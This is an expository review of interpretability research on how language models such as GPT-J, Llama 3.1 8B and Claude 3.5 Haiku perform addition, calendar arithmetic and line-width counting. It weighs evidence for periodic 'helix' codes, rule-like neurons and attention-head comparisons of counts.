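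On a circle of period T, a Clock gives each candidate c the score cos(2π(62 − c)/T). If the four circles count equally, the correct answer, 62, scores 4.00, while 52 and 72 score 3.81 and 63 scores only 1.12. A slightly noisy Clock should therefore miss by ten far more often than by one. GPT-J's errors fit this prediction. When it answered with a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 45.7 per cent of cases and 10 too high in 27.9 per cent. Failing to carry would make it 10 too low mainly when the last digits add up to ten or more, but Kantamneni and Tegmark checked for this tendency and didn't find it. However, any method that gets the last digit right more reliably than the tens digit would make the same errors.

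They also suggest why a model might use circles. A straight line fits GPT-J's number activations with an R² of 0.997 but still misplaces a typical number by about 1.6. When they added numbers using positions along the line, they got fewer than 20 per cent of the sums under 100 right, while GPT-J got more than 80 per cent right.

### From the operands to the answer

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in three stages once it has represented both numbers as helices:

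1. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the last token.
2. MLPs 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum.
3. MLPs 19 to 27, with help from a few late heads, turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

They first repeated their patching experiment at the last token. At some layers, a nine-term helix for a + b restored the correct answer better than the first 27 principal components of the real activation. The helix must therefore capture more of what later layers use than those components do, as it did for the operands.

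They then measured each component's total and direct effects on the answer's score. GPT-J has 448 attention heads, and patching just 20 of them gave 83.9 per cent of the effect of patching all of them. To find the heads that carry the operands, they gave each head the score

(1 − direct effect / total effect) × (effect of the a and b helices / effect of the a, b and a + b helices)

This score is high if the operand helices alone can reproduce most of the head's effect and later components use its output. A similar score identifies heads that carry the sum.

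| What the head carries | Number of heads | Layers | Where it attends | Where its output goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The operands | 11 | 9 to 14, except for two in layers 16 and 18 | The two numbers | Mostly to later MLPs |
| The sum | 5 | 24 to 26, except for one in layer 19 | The last token | To the output |
| Both | 4 | 15 to 18 | The numbers and the last token | To later MLPs |

To test this sorting, they replaced each operand head's output with fitted operand helices. They replaced each sum head's output with a fitted sum helix and blocked its influence on later components. This kept almost 80 per cent of the effect of the 20 heads' real outputs. The sorting used the same kinds of measurement, so the test is not independent of it, but the test shows that the assigned information is enough to reproduce most of these heads' effect.

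Eleven of the 28 MLPs account for 95 per cent of the MLPs' combined effect, and all eleven are in layers 14 to 27. The MLPs in these layers also fall into two groups. From MLP 14 to MLP 18, the sum's helix reproduces a growing share of each MLP's effect, and most of that effect passes through later components. From MLP 19 onwards, the helix fits less well and more of the effect goes directly to the output.

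### What the neurons take in

Kantamneni and Tegmark then looked inside the MLPs. They estimated every neuron's effect from its gradient and kept the top 4,587, about 1 per cent of the total. With all the others mean-ablated, GPT-J still solved 80 per cent of the problems. They fitted the input of each remaining neuron with the formula

N(a, b) = Σₜ [cₜ t + Σ_T c_{T,t} cos(2π(t − d_{T,t})/T)]

where t stands in turn for a, b and a + b, and T for the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The formula has 27 adjustable numbers and has to match the neuron's input on up to 10,000 problems. A neuron's input is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, so it should have this form if the activation at the last token consists of helices for a, b and a + b.

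Replacing the real inputs with the fitted ones kept roughly 75 per cent of the performance. In MLPs 14 to 18 the fits relied mostly on the terms for a and b, and in later MLPs on the terms for a + b. (The paper says that GPT-J's neurons then apply a sigmoid function to their inputs. GPT-J's published configuration specifies GELU, a smoothed version of the ReLU. The slip doesn't affect the fits, which describe the inputs before the function acts on them.)

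This is good evidence that the neurons read periodic features of the two numbers and their sum, but weaker evidence that they do the adding. The experiment overwrote the inputs of all the chosen neurons at once, and the formula for the later neurons already contains a + b. The experiment therefore supplied the sum, and GPT-J only had to turn it into an answer. A test of the second stage would overwrite only the inputs of the neurons in MLPs 14 to 18, using only the terms for a and b, and check whether the later layers still receive the right sum.

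### The missing multiplication

Kantamneni and Tegmark say they do not know how the MLPs turn the operand helices into the sum's helix. They suspect that the MLPs use the Clock's trigonometric identities but, like Nanda and colleagues before them, could not isolate the multiplication.

They nevertheless consider the sum's helix compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock. That seems too strong, because a model that stores numbers as helices would probably store the sum as one too, whatever method it used to add. It could produce the same helix with a lookup table that pairs last digits, or with the Pizza algorithm, which, like the Clock, ends with the cosine and sine of the full angle.

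How the heads copy the operands could help distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. If the heads write a and b into the same plane at the last token, the MLPs receive the sum of two points on a circle, as in a Pizza. If the heads use separate directions, the MLPs still have both points and could multiply their coordinates. It would also help to repeat Zhong and colleagues' small-network test, which keeps a single circle and checks whether the model fails at particular values of a − b.

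The case for the Clock is weakest in Llama 3.1 8B. The fitted helix for the sum has less effect there than in GPT-J or Pythia-6.9B, although the operand helix works well. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that Llama uses additional methods because its MLPs are gated. A neuron in a gated MLP takes two weighted sums of the activation, passes one through a non-linear function and multiplies the result by the other. Gating could allow other methods, but it should also make the Clock easier, because a gated neuron can multiply two cosines more directly than a neuron in GPT-J can.

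*Arithmetic in the Wild* narrows down where Llama 3.1 8B does the addition. The paper searches for small subspaces at the last token where swapping one operand for another produces the corresponding answer. Swapping an operand worked almost perfectly just before the MLP in layer 18 and much less well just after it, where swapping the sum began to work. This suggests that the MLP combines the operands. However, steering the sum through its periodic features required scaling them to ten times their normal size, and the paper suggests that these features alone may not fully override the later computation. This fits the weaker result for the sum's helix in the same model.

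### Neurons that look like rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) give the main rival account in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They studied Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron follows a simple rule, rather than a general algorithm or memorised sums.

They agree with Kantamneni and Tegmark that a few heads copy the operands and the operator to the last token, where MLPs in the middle and late layers produce the answer. In Llama 3 8B, 200 neurons in each of these layers are enough to account for most of the model's arithmetic. One is active when the sum is roughly between 240 and 270, and mostly raises the scores of 250 to 259. Another responds to sums with 6 as the tens digit and raises the scores of answers such as 163, 363 and 464. A third responds to operands that leave remainder 2 when divided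 by 5.

They wrote a program to compare the problems that activate each neuron with the problems that a given rule would select. It assigned the rule to the neuron if at least 60 per cent matched. For each operation, 91 per cent of the 3,200 important neurons matched at least one rule. There are many candidate rules, including overlapping ranges, remainders and digit patterns, so it would help to know how many unimportant neurons also match one.

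The interventions are more convincing than the classification. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off every neuron that followed a given rule, accuracy on the problems covered by that rule dropped from 95 per cent by an average of 29 points, and it dropped less on other problems. For individual problems, they then switched off neurons from several of the rules that applied. This reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules didn't apply. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer whose rules did apply brought accuracy close to zero.

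They found the same pattern in GPT-J. But their problems use numbers up to 300, and GPT-J answered only 23 per cent of them correctly, compared with 80.5 per cent of Kantamneni and Tegmark's problems. The knockout experiments include only problems that the model answered correctly.

The 29-point drop leaves most answers intact. Nikankin and colleagues explain this by the number of rules that support each answer, and their account of the errors fits this. Wrong answers had slightly more matching neurons than right ones, not fewer as the researchers had expected, but these neurons added less to the correct answer's score.

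### The size of the sum and its last digit

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, removed periodic features instead of neurons. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.7 per cent accuracy. Each attention layer and MLP contributes to the scores of the possible answers, and they expressed each contribution as a sum of waves. Waves with long periods raise the scores of answers of about the right size, and waves with periods of about ten or less raise the scores of answers with the right last digit or parity.

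To remove a set of waves from a layer's output, they replaced the output with the closest vector that adds none of those waves to the scores. The table shows the model's accuracy afterwards.

| Waves removed | From attention | From MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long periods | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short periods | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The errors match the roles of the waves. Without the long-period waves in the MLPs, the model tended to be wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without the short-period waves in attention, it was wrong by less than 6.

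The results suggest that attention contributes more to the last digit than the MLPs do, which seems to contradict the account of GPT-J, where MLPs do most of the computation. Both can be true, because the filter removes only waves that the output layer can read. An MLP could compute the last digit in other directions, and a later head could then write it in the form that the output layer reads. Five late heads in GPT-J appear to do this. Zhou and colleagues applied the filter only to the fine-tuned GPT-2 XL. In GPT-J they observed similar waves and found that 93 per cent of its errors were multiples of ten, but they did not intervene on the model.

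They also tested whether pretrained embeddings help a network learn addition. The smallest GPT-2, trained on addition from scratch, reached 54 per cent accuracy. With fixed embeddings from a pretrained model and the remaining weights trained from random values, it reached 100 per cent in all five runs. Pretrained embeddings therefore make addition easier to learn, but they contain more than periodic features, so this comparison cannot show that the periodic features are responsible.

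Researchers at Anthropic described a similar division in Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025. They broke its activations down into interpretable features and traced how these influence one another when the model adds 36 and 59. Two pathways combine to give 95. One estimates the size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other uses a "lookup-table" feature, which is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5.

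They also tested the lookup-table feature on another task, in which the model had to predict the year of a journal article from a list of references. The volume number was 36 and counting began from 1959, so the correct year was 1959 + 36 = 1995. When they replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with the one for adding 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998. Suppressing the original feature had little direct effect on the output but changed the answer through later features.

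The experiment shows that these features control the last digit, but not that the model stores a table. As with moving one weekday to another, the replacement is another familiar case, and a rotation would also turn a last digit of 5 into an 8. The method may also favour table-like descriptions because it represents activations with only a few active features at a time. Engels and colleagues found that an autoencoder trained in a similar way covers a circle with many separate vectors.

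### Carrying the one

A model that added the way children learn to would need to represent carries. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, used linear probes to look for them in Llama 3 8B Instruct. By layer 19, the probes could identify carries almost perfectly and could also identify the sum. When Yan applied the output layer to the activations of intermediate layers, the correct answer first became the top prediction between layers 23 and 31. Yan takes the order in which information becomes decodable as evidence that the model computes its answers rather than just retrieving them.

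The order is informative, but it is evidence from probes, and a carry can be decodable without being a step in the calculation. Suppose u(n) is the last digit of n. Then

u(a) + u(b) − u(a + b)

equals 10 if adding the last digits produces a carry, and 0 if it doesn't. For 37 + 25, it is 7 + 5 − 2 = 10. A linear probe that can recover the three last digits can therefore recover the carry too, even if the model added the numbers by rotation. The timing fits this explanation, since the carries and the sum become almost perfectly decodable at about the same layer. In the schoolbook method, the carry has to come first.

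A model's own explanation is not good evidence of how it adds. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, its answer described carrying the 1. But it had computed the sum with the same features as before, using the two pathways and no carrying.

### Can both accounts be right?

The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found do not necessarily contradict the Clock. Suppose a neuron's input is a wave of period 10 in a + b. The non-linear function suppresses the wave's negative values, so the neuron is active for some last digits and almost silent for others. The classification program could then label the neuron as following a rule about the last digit. Similarly, the response of the neuron that favours 163, 363 and 464 repeats every hundred, as a wave of period 100 would.

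The small networks that Yip and colleagues analysed show how such neurons can work together. Each neuron alone looks like a crude rule, but together they double the angle almost exactly. Switching off the neurons tuned to one part of the circle should mainly disrupt sums that fall near that part, much as in the knockout experiments.

Some neurons fit a helix less well. The Llama neuron that favours 250 to 259 doesn't also favour 150 to 159, so a wave of period 100 alone cannot explain it. The rules also include remainders after division by 3, 7 and 13, and these periods are missing from GPT-J's fitted helix. But the list of rules covers all four arithmetic operations, so some of these may play no part in addition. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) cites both papers as evidence that language models represent numbers on several circles. That is a reasonable reading of the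 neurons that detect remainders, but Nikankin and colleagues argue that periodic features are only part of the mechanism.

Evidence of coordination between the neurons would separate the accounts. A Clock or Pizza needs neurons whose preferred angles are spread around each circle and whose output angles match their inputs, while a loose collection of useful rules doesn't need this order. *Arithmetic in the Wild* found some of it in Llama 3.1 8B. In the layer 18 MLP, 28 neurons fall into separate groups, each handling one period, and each neuron writes to the plane with the same period as its own activity. Nobody has yet shown that the angles within each group fit together as they do in the small networks.

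Another way to test for rotation is to patch fitted vectors for values between 37 and 38 into "37+25=". If GPT-J adds by rotation, it should shift gradually from favoring 62 to favoring 63, with the two answers nearly tied at 37.5.

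## Llama's use of number circuits to add days and months

The MLP in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B adds months, weekdays and hours as well as plain numbers. *Arithmetic in the Wild*, by a team from Goodfire and four universities, traces how the model answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The team found that the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February in later layers. It does this even though it places the months on a circle, where six steps from August lead to February.

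### Six months after August

The model produces its answer at the last token, so the month and the offset ("six") must both reach that position. Patching experiments suggest that the offset arrives at about layer 15 and the month by layer 18. The MLP in layer 18 then combines them with the periodic features that language models use for ordinary numbers. The table shows the remainder at several periods, with a circle of months for comparison.

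| Period | August (8) | Six | Sum | Does it separate 14 from 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | Yes |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | Yes |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 | Yes |
| 12 (circle of months) | 8 | 6 | 2 | No |

On a circle of months, 2 and 14 are the same point, but the number circles represent them separately. If the model uses the number circles, its later layers have to convert 2, 14 and 26 to February. Experimenters can find out which kind of circle the model uses by testing whether its intermediate result distinguishes 2 from 14.

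Llama 3.1 8B's errors hint that it doesn't add months by rotating a circle, since passing December should make no difference to a rotation. With offsets of up to 24 months, the model answered every question correctly when the sum of the month's number and the offset was 12 or less, but only 55 per cent when it was higher. Higher sums tend to involve longer offsets, which may explain part of the gap. Even with offsets of up to 12, though, the reported percentages imply that it correctly answered only about two thirds of the questions that pass December.

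This pattern may depend on the model or the prompt's wording. The closely related Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month problems right with the prompts used by Engels and colleagues, and more than half of those problems require counting past December.

### Locating the addition

The team used distributed alignment search to find where the model adds. This method starts from a hypothesis about the calculation, in this case that the model keeps track of an input month, an offset and an answer. It then trains a small set of directions so that swapping the activations along them between two prompts changes the output as the hypothesis predicts. For example, swapping the offset from "six months after October" into "two months after April" should give October, and swapping the month should give December.

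The table shows how often the swaps worked at the last token in layer 18, on pairs of prompts set aside for testing.

| Task | Input, before the MLP | Offset, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Swapping the month worked about 80 percentage points less often just after the MLP, which appears to combine the two inputs. The inputs are cleanly separated before the MLP only in the calendar and clock tasks. In plain addition, the two numbers are already partly mixed by that point.

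Some caution is warranted about these success rates because the method searches for directions that make the swaps work. The prompts in the test pairs had also almost certainly appeared in training, since the team used only prompts that the model answered correctly, which left about 70 for weekdays.

The team also looked for the calendar circles using a probe like the one Engels and colleagues used. At the token for the month or day, they found a circle in most layers. At the last token, they could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25, although swapping the answer already worked after layer 18. The probe covered only the five directions in which the activations vary most. In Mistral 7B, Engels and colleagues could see the answer's circle only after subtracting everything that the starting day and the duration explained. Llama could therefore have a circle at layer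 18 that this probe did not detect.

### Exchanging sums between tasks

The most convincing experiments swap activations between calendar questions and plain sums. The team ran the model on "6+8=", took the part of the layer 18 activation in the answer directions for addition and months, and inserted it while the model processed an unrelated question about months. If the model uses the same code for both tasks, the model should answer "February".

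The corresponding patch produced the predicted answer at least 40 per cent of the time in all three calendar and clock tasks. In the months task, it worked about as often as the model normally answers correctly on sums in the same range. The patched model answered with a month rather than "14", so the later layers convert the sum according to the question.

In the other direction, the team patched activations from "six months after August" into an arbitrary addition problem. The model then answered 14 (8 + 6), or sometimes 114. Across the month questions, it gave the expected sum or that sum plus 100 in over 60 per cent of cases, and the patch never made a month more likely. Questions with sums of 3 and 15 produced different numbers, although both sums mean March. This could not happen if the answer were stored only on a circle of months, because 3 and 15 would be at the same point.

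The extra hundred is also consistent with a periodic code, because 14 and 114 fall at the same point on every circle. The team suggests that the model never represents the hundreds in calendar questions because the sums are always small.

The patch often revealed the right sum even when the model answered a month question incorrectly. It did so in 63 per cent of interventions for questions such as "twenty months after October", whose sum is 30. Many of the errors therefore seem to arise when the model converts the sum into a month.

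The weekday evidence is weaker than the month evidence because the researchers chose how to number the days after seeing results. With Monday as 1, patching from a weekday question into addition gave a number 4 too high, as though Monday were 5. The team adopted that numbering for the exchanges but got its best steering results with Saturday as 0, and says it does not understand how the model numbers the days. The two numberings may be compatible, because if Monday is 5, Saturday is 10, and the periods used for steering weekdays (2, 5 and 10) cannot distinguish 10 from 0.

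Steering the other tasks with probes trained on plain addition worked on average when the circles were enlarged to ten times their normal size. Results varied between prompts, with steering working well on "seven months after January" but largely failing on "three months after January". Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account of the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" because of the enlargement, but still concludes that "the proof is in the steering". The exchanges between tasks are better evidence because they use activations of normal size.

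### The 28 neurons

The MLP in layer 18 has about 14,000 neurons. To find those that write the sum, the team compared each neuron's output weights, d, with the answer directions that distributed alignment search had found, R:

ω = ‖Rd‖ / ‖d‖

This score is 1 if the neuron writes entirely within those directions and 0 if it writes nothing there. A random vector would score about 0.06. The team chose a threshold of 0.4 by eye. For plain addition, 28 neurons passed it, compared with 16 for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. Every neuron that passed for the other tasks was among the 28 for addition, except one that passed for hours.

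The neurons fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Those not used in the month and weekday tasks have the longer periods, as expected for tasks with small sums. Two neurons handle parity, and switching off only these two made the model give more probability to neighbouring months of the wrong parity.

The neurons within each group work together. The team drew each neuron's output as an arrow in the plane for its period and added the arrows. For "four hours after 18:00", the summed arrow pointed roughly to the position of 22 at each of the four periods they plotted. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both need this kind of coordination. The team showed it only for selected prompts and did not derive it from the weights.

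The paper also gives some evidence of the multiplication that earlier studies could not isolate. Each neuron in this gated MLP multiplies two signals. On the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons multiply a signal that depends mainly on the starting hour by one that depends mainly on the offset. In one neuron, the first signal is active when the hour is a multiple of five, and the second when the offset leaves remainder 1 after division by 5. Step 2 of the Clock requires multiplying a function of one input by a function of the other in this way. But the team did not test whether these products follow the Clock's formulas, and in plain addition all 28 neurons mix the two inputs in both signals.

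To measure how much the 28 neurons matter, the team zeroed their activations and, in a separate test, zeroed those of all the other neurons in the same MLP. The table covers offsets of up to one full cycle.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Only the 28 neurons active | The 28 switched off | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8% | 89.8% | 40.8% | 14.3% |
| Months | 81.3% | 77.8% | 36.8% | 8.3% |
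| Hours | 93.1% | 80.6% | 50.7% | 4.2% |
| Plain addition | 94.6% | 86.4% | 24.1% | 0.5% |

So 0.2 per cent of the MLP's neurons do most of its work on these tasks. The losses in plain addition came mainly from problems with two large numbers, so the team probably missed some neurons with long periods. Over all month offsets up to 24, accuracy even rose from 64.9 to 70.8 per cent with only the 28 active. (The paper labels these figures as covering offsets of 13 to 24, but 64.93 per cent is 187 of 288, which is the full set of questions.)

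Switching off the 28 neurons removed 61 per cent of the model's advantage over guessing on months, 66 per cent on weekdays, 48 per cent on hours and 75 per cent on plain addition. Other components must supply the rest, and the experiments don't show whether they add in the same way. Switching off the 28 also reduced accuracy on all six alternative wordings tested, though the model already did poorly on some of them.

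### Three roles for a calendar circle

Engels and colleagues called the calendar circles "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks. This could mean that the circle carries the input, that the model does the addition on the circle, or that the circle holds the answer, and the evidence differs for each.

Patching the circle at the day's or month's own token showed that the circle can carry the input in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The newer work doesn't overturn that. But even if the models need the circle to answer, they might not add by rotating it. The circle could supply the input to an addition done another way. When Gupta and colleagues steered the weekday's token in Llama 3.1 8B, they found a step-like response. This would make sense if the later layers only need to identify the day in order to convert it to a number.

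The exchanged sums are strong evidence that Llama 3.1 8B does not do its main addition on a circle of months. Instead, it adds with the circles it uses for numbers. The experiments cannot rule out a weaker calendar rotation alongside the base-10 addition, since the model keeps some of its ability without the 28 neurons.

The circle also represents the answer in late layers. Engels and colleagues suggested that a Clock or Pizza algorithm might produce the answer in Mistral 7B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the corresponding circle becomes detectable only after the sum has formed, so it could simply result from converting 14 into February. The team did not analyse that conversion, which could use a lookup table that maps 2, 14 and 26 to February or involve its own rotation.

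The statistics of text can also produce a calendar circle without any arithmetic. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) removed every sentence in which two months appear together. The geometry persisted, apparently because how often many other words are used also varies with the time of year.

### Other models and later work

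Nobody appears to have repeated the exchange between tasks on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, the models in the original circle experiments. *Arithmetic in the Wild* tested only Llama 3.1 8B and warns against assuming that other models work the same way. It also covers only forward addition, not questions such as "four months before July".

Both older models have number circles that could support the same method. In *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* (2024), Levy and Geva found a separate circle for each decimal digit in both models. Shifting a digit by 5 on its circle often changed the number to match. But these experiments tested numbers, not months.

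Mistral 7B has some of Llama 3.1 8B's trouble with month problems that pass December, but less of it, judging by the errors that Engels and colleagues list. Mistral got 13 of the 78 problems that pass December wrong, and 6 of the 66 that don't. This is not strong evidence against base-10 addition in Mistral, because a model could add in base 10 and also be good at converting the sum to a month.

The closest follow-up is *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), which fine-tuned a model on the same months task to correct its errors. Training on the right answers sharpened the circles of periods 2, 5 and 10 at layer 18, but not those of other periods. Training could have strengthened a circle of period 12 instead, so the result supports the base-10 account, though it does not independently test the 28 neurons. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) cites the work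 and examines a similar reuse of components for counting down.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* calls the result surprising because researchers had expected the model to add days and months using its circular representations of them. The paper overstates the evidence when it says that the model performs all kinds of addition in a circuit of 28 neurons, because the model still answered half of the hours questions correctly with those neurons switched off.

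An experiment in Llama 3 8B could connect the older circle patching with the newer results. The experimenter would move the point on the month circle from August to October in "six months after August", then patch the resulting sum into an addition problem. If the model outputs 16 instead of 14, the month circle supplies a number to base-10 addition.

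## The curve that counts characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The addition experiments show which layers read the number helix, but much less about what those layers do with it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) came closer to identifying the operation in a simpler task, predicting where a line of text ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, they studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same model in which Anthropic researchers had traced the addition of 36 and 59, and found individual attention heads whose weights compare one curved code with another.

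### Lines of fixed width

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines cut at a fixed width, so a model trained on such text has to predict the line breaks as well as the words. This is hard because tokens vary in length and the model isn't given character counts. Gurnee and colleagues made test texts by replacing the line breaks in ordinary prose with new ones, each placed at the last word boundary within a limit, which ranged from 15 to 150 characters. Haiku adapted to every width, and by the third line it predicted most breaks correctly.

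In the paper's main example, the line limit is 50 characters and the current line reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, so 8 are left. The next word, "aluminum", needs 9, counting the space before it, so the model should start a new line. If the text describes element 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

The model therefore needs the number of characters so far, the line width, the space left and the length of the next word. The prompt doesn't state the width, but the model can infer it from earlier lines. The newline token at the end of each line encodes that line's length.

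### A good probe that hides the shape

A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicts the character count with an R² of 0.985. This shows that some direction tracks the count, but the count could occupy other directions too. A linear probe would do equally well on a helix, because it could use the height and ignore the other two coordinates.

The R² of 0.985 also makes the probe look more precise than it is. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, the typical error would be about 5 characters, while the "aluminum" example depends on a single character. Gurnee and colleagues say that they began with probes of this kind and made little progress. They found the shape only after they used a sparse dictionary, similar to the autoencoders used to find the weekday circles, to identify which quantities to look for.

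To see the curve's shape, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count, which gave 150 vectors. Six principal components capture 95 per cent of their variance. In the first three components, the averages form a twisting curve that resembles a helix, and in the other three they form a more complicated twist. Ten dictionary features cover the same curve, each active over a range of counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. They treat the features and the curve as two descriptions of one representation.

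As two counts on the curve move further apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again, a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call "ringing". They attribute it to a shortage of dimensions. With 150 dimensions, every count could resemble its neighbours and be unrelated to all the others. The closest approximation in a few dimensions keeps only the strongest waves in that pattern of similarities, and omitting the weaker ones produces the ringing. A code built entirely from cosine and sine waves explains at most 10 per cent less of the variance in Haiku's curve than principal components do.

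### Comparing two counts with a dot product

An attention head uses two matrices to determine which earlier tokens it copies from. The query matrix turns the current token's activation into a short vector, and the key matrix turns each earlier token's activation into another. The head multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. This sum, called the dot product, is the earlier token's score, and a higher score means more attention.

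A head could therefore detect a nearly full line if the score between the current token and an earlier newline peaked when the count was slightly below the width. A one-dimensional code cannot produce such a peak. If the count i and the width k are single numbers, their dot product is i × k, which grows with i. The matrices can rescale the two numbers, and a constant can shift them, but for any given width the score is still a straight line in i.

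On a circle, the same operation gives a peak. Suppose that each character is worth 2 degrees, so the count i lies at the angle 2i and the width k at the angle 2k. If the query matrix rotates the counts forward by 10 degrees, the score becomes

cos(2k − 2i − 10)

with the angle in degrees. It is highest when k − i = 5, that is, when five characters are left. The table compares the two codes for lines of 50 and 100 characters.

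| Count so far | One number, width 50 | One number, width 100 | Circle, width 50 | Circle, width 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 0.87 | −0.64 |
| 45 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 1.00 | −0.17 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| 95 | – | 9,500 | – | 1.00 |
| 100 | – | 10,000 | – | 0.98 |

If lengths are represented as single numbers, a half-empty line 100 characters wide scores twice as high as a full line 50 characters wide. The circle avoids this because the same rotation corresponds to the same distance from the end of the line at both widths.

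Researchers struggled to locate the multiplication in the addition networks, but it is easy to locate here because attention always multiplies queries by keys. The head needs to rotate the counts only by a constant angle, which a matrix can do. The dot product then compares the two angles, much as the last part of the Clock algorithm compares the sum with each candidate answer.

Curves other than a circle could also work. If the code for a count were the three numbers i, i² and 1, suitable matrices could produce the score −(k − i − 5)², which peaks in the same place. But i² runs from 1 to 22,500, and transformers rescale their activations before each layer, which removes differences in vector length. Gurnee and colleagues object similarly to storing 150 counts along a single line, because either the vectors would have to become very long or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart.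 A curve that bends through several dimensions can keep the vectors at similar lengths and the counts well separated.

A weakness of the single circle in the table is that its score hardly changes over the last five characters, from 1.00 to 0.98. The score of a second circle that turns 12 degrees per character would fall from 1 to 0.5 over the same stretch, but this circle repeats every 30 characters, so it also scores 1 at a count of 15. Adding the two scores gives a sharper peak of 2 at the right count, but also a false near-match of 1.5 at 15, which is a small example of ringing. The head exaggerates the differences between scores when it turns them into attention weights, and Gurnee and colleagues say this protects the model from such false matches.

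### What the boundary heads do

To test whether a real head works this way, Gurnee and colleagues trained a probe for each possible count and another for each possible width. They used a head identified in their earlier analysis, which they call a boundary head, and passed the count probes' directions through its query matrix and the width probes' directions through its key matrix. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

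| Where the directions are compared | Best match | Highest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | Count equals width | About 0.25 |
| After the boundary head's matrices | Count slightly below width | About 1 |
| After the matrices of a random head in the same layer | Almost no pattern | – |

In the residual stream the two curves are similar in shape but mostly lie in different directions. The head's matrices bring them together and slide one along the other, so each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Gurnee and colleagues call this a "twist". It requires a single matrix to move all the counts along the curve by the same amount, which not every curved code allows. They show that codes made of waves do, because the matrix can rotate each wave by its own angle.

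The output of one such head is not enough to determine how much space is left. It is close to one-dimensional and grows as the head attends more to the newline. If it peaks with 11 characters left, it will be about equally strong with 5 left and with 17 left. The output of head 0, in Gurnee and colleagues' numbering, does not distinguish 5 from 17.

Haiku has at least three of these heads in the same layer, each with a different offset, and similar sets in other layers. Head 0's output changes most when there are 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters left, head 1's between 10 and 20, and head 2's between 5 and 15. The sum of their outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which the different numbers of remaining characters are fairly evenly spaced. Several heads are needed because each can only take weighted combinations of its inputs, so a single head cannot add much curvature that those inputs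 lack.

### Whether the next word fits

The boundary heads respond the same way whether the next word is "tin" or "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues found that, about nine tenths of the way through its layers, the model represents the space left on the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

This perpendicular arrangement makes the comparison easy. Eight characters of space and a nine-character word become the point (8, 9), while nine characters of space and an eight-character word become (9, 8). These points lie on opposite sides of the line where space and length are equal, so a weighted sum, space minus length, is enough to determine whether the word fits. If the model instead stored both quantities in the same direction and added them, both cases would give 17, although only the second word fits. Storing them in opposite directions would also allow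 the comparison, but the model would lose their separate values.

Gurnee and colleagues derived such a boundary from the average activations and tested it on real text. It reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning that 91 per cent of the time, a random position that needs a line break scores higher than a random position that doesn't. They attribute the errors partly to their three-dimensional classifier and partly to Haiku's imperfect predictions of the next word.

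The classifier is a probe, so its success does not show that Haiku uses the same boundary. Some evidence suggests that the model combines the two quantities. Late in the network, some dictionary features are active only when the likely next word is too long for the space left. On the "aluminum" prompt, the two largest inputs to one of these features are a feature for the approaching end of the line and a feature for the word "aluminum". Gurnee and colleagues also looked for a more general mechanism that would take the probability of every word too long to fit and add it to the line break's, but Haiku doesn't seem to have one.

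### Changing the count

The first intervention set the count's subspace to zero at one early layer. This greatly increased the model's loss when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. Removing a random subspace of the same size did little harm. A random subspace usually carries much less of the activation's variation, so this comparison slightly favors the conclusion that the count's subspace matters. But general damage to the model should also have worsened its predictions of ordinary words, and those barely changed.

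In a second test, the researchers replaced the count in the "aluminum" prompt. If μ₄₂ is the average activation for the true count of 42 and μ_c the average for another count c, the patched activation is

a′ = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They tried a range of values for c, each time patching the last two tokens at three neighbouring early layers. Changing only the curve's six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. This patch leaves the rest of the activation in place, unlike the one Engels and colleagues used for weekdays. Any other traces of the true count at those positions were too weak to preserve the original prediction. However, the test covers only one prompt.

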